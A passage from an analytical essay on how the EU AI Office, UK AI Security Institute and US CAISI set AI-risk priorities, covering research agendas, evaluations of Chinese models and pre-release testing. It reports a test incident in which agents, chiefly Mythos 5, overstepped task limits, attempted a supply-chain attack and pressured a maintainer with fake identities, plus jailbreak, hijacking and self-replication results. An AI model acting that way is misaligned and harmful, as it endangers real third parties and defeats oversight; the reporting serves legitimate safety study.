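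The division of labour between laws therefore only partly explains the short list. It doesn't explain the timing, because the other laws already existed in December 2024, when discrimination was still on the compulsory list. Companies' reluctance to sign is a plausible reason for the change. Slaughter and May report that several large providers had said they would not sign the version before the March draft. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that one workshop participant spoke of needing to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on innovation. The drafters may equally have read the statute more strictly after further legal advice, and the published drafts don't show which reason mattered more.

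### Whose priorities the Code shows

Independent experts, rather than civil servants, drafted the Code, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Nine of them, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led the Safety and Security chapter. Around 1,000 participants commented, including companies, academics, civil society groups and representatives of member states. The drafters received 427 submissions before they began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The consumer organisation BEUC had been contributing since September 2024, according to its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025).

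The AI Office still had considerable influence. It selected the lead drafters, gave them legal advice and, together with a board of member states, had to judge the Code adequate. The Code therefore shows what outside experts proposed and the directorate was willing to accept. That makes it weaker evidence about the directorate than a document written by its own staff.

The experts' own views do not fully explain the list either. Bengio also led the International AI Safety Report, which treats bias and privacy violations as established harms of general-purpose AI, and both CDT's analysis and the joint letter quote it in criticising the Code. The AI Office had the same parent directorate throughout, so that cannot explain why discrimination became an optional risk in the Code between December and March.

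The AI Act probably explains the code's choice of risks more than the directorate does. Legislators wrote a definition that favours risks from the most capable models, and they put most other harms in different chapters. Where the Act gives the Commission other work, the results look more like those of an online platform regulator. For example, a separate code on labelling AI-generated content had more than 180 signatories when the Commission published its first list.

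The research that the AI Office commissions is better evidence of its own priorities. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into six lots: one for each of the four compulsory risks, one for "sociotechnical" risks and one for software to test AI agents. The lots follow the Code closely, which may mean that the office is preparing to check signatories' reports. The exception is the sociotechnical lot, which matches none of the Code's compulsory risks. It lets the office study harms, such as discrimination, that signatories may decide to leave out. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, also published *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks in General-Purpose AI Models* in 2025.

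## The research agenda of the UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does almost entirely research, whereas the EU AI Office commissions research only as a small part of its work. AISI's studies, tests and grants therefore show its priorities. Ministers' descriptions are less reliable. When they renamed the institute in February 2025, they presented its direction as both new and unchanged.

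### From safety to security

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained the name in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that the institute would concentrate on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

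The main addition was a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed.

Bias and freedom of speech were dropped from the institute's agenda. Kyle wrote that his department was dealing with them through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. As he described them, neither programme has much to do with freedom of speech, so that subject may no longer belong to any programme. In the letter, Kyle kept one concern unrelated to crime, the possibility that risks come "from the models themselves".

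The announcements differ on how much changed. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), a defence trade association's summary of the Munich announcement, protecting the country and its citizens from crime "will become founding principles" of British AI policy. In the statement to Parliament, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the same aim "will continue to be a driving principle", and the new name reflects priorities the team had "always focussed on".

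The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also told the press that its focus "from the start has been on security" (Fortune, 2025). But McKeon (2025), in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*, described a focus that was ending. Some outside experts agreed. The Independent's headline, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. By the end of the year, the institute's new director also described a change, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that AISI had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025).

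### Six domains

AISI published its agenda in May 2025, less than three months after the renaming. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* has six risk domains, in this order:

| Domain | What AISI wants to find out | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Whether AI can support or carry out serious cyberattacks, and how skilled the attacker must be | Misuse |
| Dual-use science | Whether a model's scientific ability could help someone do harm | Misuse |
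| Criminal misuse | How much more AI helps a criminal than the internet already does | Misuse |
| Autonomous systems | Whether models can get round human control, and whether they tend to try | Mostly misalignment |
| Societal resilience | Which large-scale problems appear as businesses and the public adopt AI | Partly consumer harm |
| Human influence | Whether AI can manipulate, deceive or subtly steer people | Consumer harm, misuse or misalignment |

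None of the six is content control. AISI measures how political conversations with chatbots affect people's beliefs, but it does not propose forbidding any answers.

AISI's work on crime shows how it builds a test for an area of risk. Its staff worked with other parts of government to write requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without alerting the auditors. They reworded the requests many times and put them to a range of models. Another model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This measures whether a model complies, but not whether its advice would work.

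The cyber team had built more than 80 automated tests by May 2025. It also has specialists question models directly, because automated tests often miss what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. It planned to compare unskilled people using AI with others who had only the internet.

AISI gives no details of its dual-use science work. In his letter, Kyle names its main partner in this work as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which is part of the Ministry of Defence.

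Societal resilience was new in 2025 and is the most loosely defined domain. It includes overreliance on AI, unreliable answers that endanger health, job losses, and markets that become unstable because many AI agents interact. Only the first two are clearly consumer harms. Job losses and unstable markets fit none of the four kinds of risk. The human influence domain is closer to consumer protection. AISI wants to know whether people form one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and whether AI advice on health or relationships leaves them better or worse off.

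The agenda also has chapters on remedies. The safeguards team attacks the measures meant to make models refuse harmful requests, then helps developers repair them. The alignment team holds that no known method reliably stops a sufficiently capable system from getting round its safeguards and causing harm. It looks for mathematical guarantees, backed by experiments, that such a system would be honest, since a deceptive one could hide its other flaws. Other researchers study how people can monitor and control AI systems they can't fully trust.

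The agenda's list of domains starts with three kinds of misuse, which suggests a security body's priorities. Its chapters are split more evenly, with three mainly on misuse (cyber, crime and safeguards) and three mainly on misalignment (autonomous systems, control and alignment). That split is an imperfect guide to priorities, because research agendas favour unsolved problems and the missing chapter on dual-use science would give misuse more chapters than misalignment.

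### What AISI published in 2025 and 2026

AISI announces most of its papers and tools on its blog, so the posts offer a way to check whether the agenda describes the work AISI does. The blog lists 33 posts for 2025 and 41 for 2026 up to 26 October. The table sorts them by main subject, judged from titles and summaries, and counts each post once.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and human control | 7 | 10 |
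| Cyberattack and cyber defence | 0 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology | 0 | 2 |
| Crime and fraud | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 6 | 1 |
| Influence on people and society | 4 | 4 |
| Testing methods, tools and engineering | 5 | 7 |
| Partnerships, overviews and other | 9 | 7 |
| Total | 33 | 41 |

Excluding the last two subjects, which concern no particular risk, leaves 19 posts for 2025 and 27 for 2026. Misalignment accounts for 37% of them in both years. Misuse, which covers the four rows below misalignment, rose from 42% to 48%. Reclassifying two or three posts would erase that rise, so it is safer to conclude that the balance between misuse and misalignment hardly changed.

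AISI's writing on misuse was mostly about safeguards in 2025, and in 2026 it was mostly about what models can do in a cyberattack. The criminal misuse team, the most publicised addition when the institute was renamed, accounts for few posts in either year. Those posts covered future crime, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and fraud.

The tally is least reliable for secret work. UK AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive. The two posts on chemistry and biology therefore reflect publication policy more than effort, as AISI's results in those fields show.

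### The Frontier AI Trends Report

AISI published many of those results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. The report draws on two years of tests of more than 30 leading systems, some of which were tested before release.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
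| Biology questions, compared with PhD-level experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time needed to break a model's biological safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, on a model released six months later |

In AISI's biology results, people without expertise who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. AISI also found a way through the safeguards of every system it tested, so the better defences only increased the time this took, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

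The self-replication tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. Models did worse at the later steps, such as keeping a copy of themselves running. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that deliberately underperformed, and found none that reasoned openly about doing so.

Persuasion and emotional reliance affect more people, though the results on them are less alarming. Larger models changed people's political views more, and the techniques that made models most persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the internet.

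In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. AISI's summary reports the 33% as "over a third". *Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts, reports a similar figure of 31%, but this is a share of regular language model users and covers only personal and emotional support.

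These figures measure use rather than dependence. AISI's evidence of dependence comes from a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a companion app. During one service outage, posts rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, and many people described anxiety, poor sleep or neglected responsibilities. People who post about an outage are probably among the most attached users, so the finding shows that dependence exists but not how common it is.

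The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security first and human influence last. Some of the cyber figures soon went out of date. AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete doubled about every eight months, but in 2026 it reported a doubling every few months, with the pace still increasing.

### Alignment grants and the July 2026 incident

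In February 2026, a year after it was renamed, UK AISI announced the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment. New partners had joined, bringing the total funding to £27 million. Some of that is presumably the partners' money, but the grants are still strong evidence that the renaming did not make misalignment a lower priority, because nothing obliged a body with "security" in its name to fund them.

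AISI also kept testing models for misalignment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes scenarios that vary how much autonomy a model has and whether it faces replacement. None of the tested models could reliably tell these scenarios from real use.

In July 2026, AI agents in a cyber test acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Their task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and agents took such actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

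In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. It proposed a harmful change to an open-source project, researched the project's maintainers, and used fake identities to press one of them to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

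AISI had created some of the conditions for this by giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents broke the limits even in runs where they had what they needed. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told Scientific American that the common failure in this and similar incidents at AI companies was a lack of monitoring.

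In response, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, with help from the NCSC. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AISI's researchers spent several more weeks investigating why the model had behaved that way, although better containment would have prevented the harm whatever its motives. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test in simulation, read the model's reasoning, and asked it what the task allowed.

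Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked, it said that an attack would harm real people, so its conduct was not just an honest mistake about where the test ended. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count harmful conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning says that the situation is simulated, because otherwise a model could explain away any bad result.

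Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reports the unsanctioned conduct in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about a fifth. That rate comes from a single hard task with unusual settings, and AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely such conduct is elsewhere.

The investigation is weaker evidence of AISI's priorities than the grants, because any organisation would examine its own accident. But seven of the ten posts on misalignment in 2026 came out before AISI disclosed the incident, so AISI was already interested in the subject. The case also shows that labels can mislead, because the test belonged to the cyber programme and AISI filed the alignment findings under "Organisation", and neither label identifies the conduct as misalignment.

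### Did the work change, or only the name?

The institute's work already looked like security research before the renaming. In May 2024 UK AISI reported testing leading models' safeguards and their cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities. None of the 23 posts it lists for 2024 has a title or summary about bias or free speech. It may have studied those subjects without publishing the results, but the renaming ended little public work on them.

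The evidence that the institute really moved towards security is its new criminal misuse team, its closer ties with the Home Office, and its nine cyber posts of 2026. The cyber posts are weak evidence, because if the renaming had led to them, some should have appeared in 2025, and none did. The cyber tests already existed before the renaming, since the Trends Report contains cyber results going back to 2023.

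New models gave AISI much more reason to publish when it did than its name did, which was already over a year old. In spring 2026 it reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and then found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

The renaming therefore seems to have changed AISI's description more than its research, at least in public. But it did rule out the institute starting to study discrimination later.

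### A security agenda in a science ministry

AISI was still part of DSIT, the science ministry, when it wrote its agenda. The agenda puts cyberattacks first, which counts against the idea that ministries explain which risks these bodies prioritise, under the test set out at the start.

UK AISI's criteria for choosing subjects explain much of that order. It favours risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models in particular make worse, and for which a government research body is best placed to deliver solutions. Most consumer harms fail at least one of these criteria. For example, a model doesn't need to be advanced to flatter a lonely user, and universities can study the effects.

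AISI's partners also influence which risks it prioritises. It develops its cyberattack scenarios with the NCSC and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and its crime scenarios with the Home Office and the police. A research institute would naturally consult these bodies because they know which attacks are plausible, and by doing so AISI takes on their view of what is dangerous, regardless of which ministry pays its staff.

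The argument that security served DSIT's economic mission is plausible, but it is weak support for the ministerial explanation. Kyle did say that the new approach would help "unleash AI and grow the economy", and the agenda discusses economic growth before risk. However, a ministry for growth could justify almost any safety work as a way of building trust in the technology. DSIT also kept its work on bias in other teams, so the institute's agenda never represented all of the department's concerns.

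The science ministry's influence is clearer in how AISI works. AISI publishes papers, releases its testing software for free, funds outside researchers and runs large experiments, including a persuasion study with over 76,000 participants published in *Science*. It also funds mathematical work on whether a future superintelligence could be honest, which few police or intelligence agencies would do.

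The Cabinet Office has had little time to influence AISI's work since it took over in July 2026. Of the nine posts that AISI published from August to late October, four are about the July incident or a new model that behaved in the same way, and two are about biology. The incident would probably have taken up much of AISI's time in the autumn under any minister.

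## The US institute's change of priorities and its evaluations of Chinese models

Britain's institute continued much the same research after it was renamed. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute and rewrote its tasks too, but left it in the Commerce Department. A sharp change in its priorities would therefore be evidence against the idea that an institute's ministry explains which risks it prioritises.

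### Priorities under Biden

NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 at President Biden's direction. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published its strategic vision in May 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the vision rests on the principles that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. The institute's three goals were to advance that science, spread good practice and support the institutions working on safety. None of the goals mentions China or foreign competition.

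The institute intended to cover risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). In the Commerce Department's announcement, Raimondo said that societies upholding "human rights, safety, and trust" should write the rules for AI.

Before it was renamed, the institute had already set up a taskforce to test AI models for national-security risks, with experts from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce continued to expand under CAISI. Comparing only the two names would therefore exaggerate the change in priorities.

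### The new mandate of 2025

Raimondo had said that safety fosters innovation, but her successor, Howard Lutnick, treated rules made in the name of safety as an obstacle to innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

CAISI's new task list limits its national-security evaluations to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The list omits individual rights and loss of control. The additions mostly concern other countries. CAISI was to assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether "adversary" systems contain backdoors or spread "malign foreign influence". It would also work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that administers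 export controls.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from safety to "secure innovation", and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he said CAISI would hold companies to national security standards but also promised that standards would not limit them. Both have a point, since the institute continued its security testing but considered a narrower range of harms.

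The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* made the mandate more specific in July. It directed CAISI to study whether the output of advanced Chinese models reflects Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate". This instruction appears in a chapter on free speech, which also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The administration thus wanted NIST to drop misinformation as a general AI risk while having CAISI look for one kind of it in Chinese models. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out, however, that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

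The plan still included some work on misalignment. It recommended that CAISI work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on methods for controlling AI systems and understanding how they work internally. But CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models, the main published result of the new mandate, have a different emphasis.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST, the 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

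The best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three Chinese models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

The gap was much wider in the security tests. In the hijacking tests, agents running R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

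CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. It reported that downloads of DeepSeek models had nonetheless risen by nearly 1,000% since January. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks, about 25% more than the American open-weight model used for comparison (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

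### How CAISI scored agreement with the Party

For the political test, CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, as iHLS, a security news site, describes. Each question came with "narrative flags", which mark the Party talking points that an answer might repeat. In its later report on the model Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI defines the "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of these talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question:

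$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{talking points repeated in answer } i}{\text{talking points flagged for question } i}$$

*N* is the number of questions. Suppose one question has four flagged talking points and the model's answer repeats one of them, so it scores 25%. A second question has five, and the answer repeats none, so it scores 0%. The model's score over the two questions is the average, 12.5%.

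The fourfold ratio between DeepSeek's models and the American ones comes from this kind of count, and it sounds more dramatic than the underlying scores. V3.1 scored 5% in English and 12% in Chinese, according to TechRepublic, so even in Chinese it did not repeat most of the talking points. iHLS reports that the behaviour was consistent in both languages, but although it appeared in both, the rates differed.

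The score also measures whether a model repeats talking points, which is narrower than measuring censorship. A model that refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown would presumably get a perfect score unless CAISI also flagged refusals. China's own content standard gives a fuller picture by measuring refusals separately.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics questioned CAISI's choice of American models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* notes that CAISI left out Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, although others had found that it generated misinformation and hateful language. Including Grok might not have changed the result on political narratives much, because the test counts only Chinese Communist Party narratives. The omission matters more for any broader claim that American models are trustworthy.

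American models are not a neutral baseline when they answer in Chinese. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked American models the same political questions in English and Chinese. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its English answer 68.8% of the time. Some of the slant in a Chinese model's answers may therefore come from Chinese text that American models also learn from. CAISI's comparison with American models helps to separate that effect from whatever DeepSeek added, but the ratio does not measure how far either group's answers are from an accurate account.

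The security results depend on how CAISI runs the models. It downloads open-weight Chinese models and runs them on its own servers. For the security and safeguard tests in its 2026 report on GLM-5.2, it tested closed American models with the developer's extra filters switched on, but added no such filters to the Chinese models. CAISI says testing the Chinese companies' own online services might give different results. If it used the same arrangement in 2025, some of the gap between 94% and 8% came from filters around the American models rather than the models themselves. The comparison is still fair for a company choosing between a finished American service and a Chinese model run on its own computers, but it is less fair as a measure of how well the developers trained their models.

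The cost comparison matched models by performance rather than size, as iHLS notes. That seems right for a buyer, who pays for results. However, the fact that one American model is cheaper than V3.1 does not support NIST's headline claim that DeepSeek lags on cost in general.

### From Kimi K2 Thinking to Kimi K3

CAISI published at least four more evaluations of Chinese models by July 2026, each of them narrower than the first.

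| Models and date | General ability | Cyber ability | Agent hijacking | Safeguards | Party narratives | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cyber and biology | No | No | No |
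| Kimi K3, July 2026 | No | Yes | No | Cyber only | No | No | No |

Only cyber ability appears in all five reports. None has a separate test for help with chemical weapons, although the mandate names them, and none includes a test for misalignment or emotional dependence.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, in four languages with an expanded set of political questions. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores are not comparable with those in the first DeepSeek report because the question set was larger. A month after the model's release, people had downloaded it a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1 at the same stage, and less than a twentieth as often as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

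For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) concentrated on how far China was behind. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The method estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the chance of model *i* solving task *j* is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts ability to a points scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's.

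CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed at the level of GPT-5, about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results put it close to models only two months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, which protects against picking the ones that favoured American companies. It also included private tests, which DeepSeek could hardly have trained for but which outsiders cannot check.

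This time, CAISI's cost comparison favoured the Chinese model, V4 Pro. CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per token (the small unit of text that developers charge for), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The gap looks smaller in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). This open-weight model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In cyber tasks it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. Two months earlier, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* had reported that CAISI saw the gap widening. Different benchmarks and margins of error could explain some of the difference, but CAISI's results do not point to a steadily growing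 American lead.

GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking far better than one would expect of a Chinese model after reading the first DeepSeek report. CAISI placed malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, but never hijacked the model. Attacks sometimes worked when an automated system tailored them to the model, and the closed American models resisted such attacks better.

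GLM-5.2's safeguards depended on how a request was worded. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop working attacks on software step by step without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI warns that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so misuse is at least as easy as the tests show.

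CAISI evaluated Kimi K3 jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, and the evaluation covered only cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes published these results on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, so companies had a little time to prepare.

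### Why the censorship test disappeared

None of the three 2026 reports in the table includes the test of Party narratives. A White House order to pause publication probably does not explain the omission. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported in June that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, but the report on V4 Pro, published in May, already lacked the test. CAISI also published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after the order, so the pause either did not cover Chinese models or did not last.

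Turnover in CAISI's leadership may have contributed. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August that the White House had removed CAISI's head, Collin Burns, in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he had worked. Khanna also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

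The likelier reason is that officials had become more worried about cyberattacks. By June they feared that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out such attacks or develop biological weapons, and both July reports concentrate on such dangers. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 also limited CAISI to a selection of cyber tests. CAISI may still run the political test privately, because the Action Plan requires publication only "as appropriate".

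Congress did not divide strictly by party over CAISI's work. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, had written to the White House in June asking it to let CAISI keep publishing, and praised its work on the relative ability and security flaws of Chinese models. The letter does not mention political narratives, whereas Khanna, a Democrat, asked for the censorship test promised in a Republican president's plan.

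### Content control, security or trade?

The censorship test resembles content control, but neither Representative Darin LaHood nor Lutnick proposed forbidding chatbots to give particular answers. LaHood hoped the DeepSeek report would win support for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*. Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

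President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued the same day as the Action Plan, comes closer to content control. The plan recommends that the government buy language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". But this condition applies only to government purchases, and CAISI's tests of Chinese models do not enforce it.

There is a reasonable security argument for the test. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, treats both the covert censorship required by Chinese law and the app's transfer of user data to China as threats. *Guided Intelligence*, by the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, also presents the slant in Chinese models as a problem of foreign influence. Developers who built on those models struggled to remove the slant, so Europeans could encounter it in a chatbot without knowing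 where the underlying model came from. The agency's job is to counter foreign influence, so it had no obvious commercial reason to share the American concern.

The danger may be smaller than either document suggests. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model whose output stated that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps in China. The output of another model, which developers had made from it, acknowledged "internment-type facilities". The slant evidently does not always pass to models built from the original. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking also suggest that Americans asking in English will see much less of it than people asking in Chinese.

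Trade competition better explains other parts of the evaluations. They covered models' prices and download counts, which are not security flaws, and Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek results by declaring that "American AI dominates". But CAISI later published a cost comparison that mostly favoured DeepSeek, which an agency engaged only in promotion would have left out. Competition seems to have influenced what CAISI chose to measure more than the results it reported.

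In Washington, the security and trade arguments have since merged. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment because it was cheap and worked, but removing it later cost billions of dollars. On this view, low prices are part of the danger because they make American companies dependent on Chinese suppliers. The committee's first group of recommendations calls for building an American alternative.

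Because the rule is to classify by remedy, the censorship test counts as attention to security and trade competition, not to content control. None of the four kinds of risk covers competition, so a coder who used only those four would miss much of what CAISI's reports on Chinese models are about.

### What changed while the ministry stayed the same

In 2025, individual rights disappeared from the institute's priorities and Chinese models became much more prominent. Trump's officials put the new tasks in writing within six months of taking office, so the change of government is a more obvious explanation than the Commerce Department's mission, which cannot account for either change.

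The change of administration explains the priorities the institute dropped better than the ones it added. DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, the month Trump took office, and NIST says its release drove the use of Chinese models. A Democratic administration might well have tested those models too, and Khanna's letter suggests that some Democrats would have wanted more attention to propaganda. But no new model made discrimination or misinformation less of a problem that year, so the decision to drop those two priorities looks political.

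A second change came between December 2025 and July 2026, when the institute replaced the political test with tests of cyberattacks and biology safeguards. Trump was still president and Lutnick still ran Commerce, so the timing fits better with new abilities in AI models, and officials' alarm about them, than with an explanation based on the ministry or the governing party.

Commerce has several missions, so the ministerial explanation could still hold if Raimondo relied on NIST's tradition of measurement and Lutnick on the department's work for American industry. That is plausible, but the ministry would then explain only the range of priorities, and its political leaders would choose among them. Even then, the explanation doesn't easily account for national-security testing, which continued under both secretaries although it is among the least typical work for a commerce department.

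## Government tests of frontier models before release

CAISI could test most of the Chinese models without asking permission because it could download them. To test a closed model that Anthropic or OpenAI has not yet released, it needs the developer to give it access, and the developer's terms affect what it can test.

### How a test comes about

The developer and the institute first sign an agreement. The agreements NIST announced in May 2026 let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, in classified environments if necessary, with help from other government staff. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, so the change of administration altered the contracts as well as the public mandate. The Commerce Department later removed its announcement of the new agreements without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The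 US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

The developer then gives CAISI the model, frequently with reduced safeguards or none, because testers cannot measure a model's knowledge of pathogens if its safeguards block the answers. To test the safeguards, CAISI needs a version much closer to the one the public will use.

The testers usually have little time. In 2024 the American and British institutes had what they called a limited period of access, and they gave their findings to the developer before release. They published their results 28 days after Anthropic released its upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13 days after OpenAI released o1.

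### The joint tests of 2024

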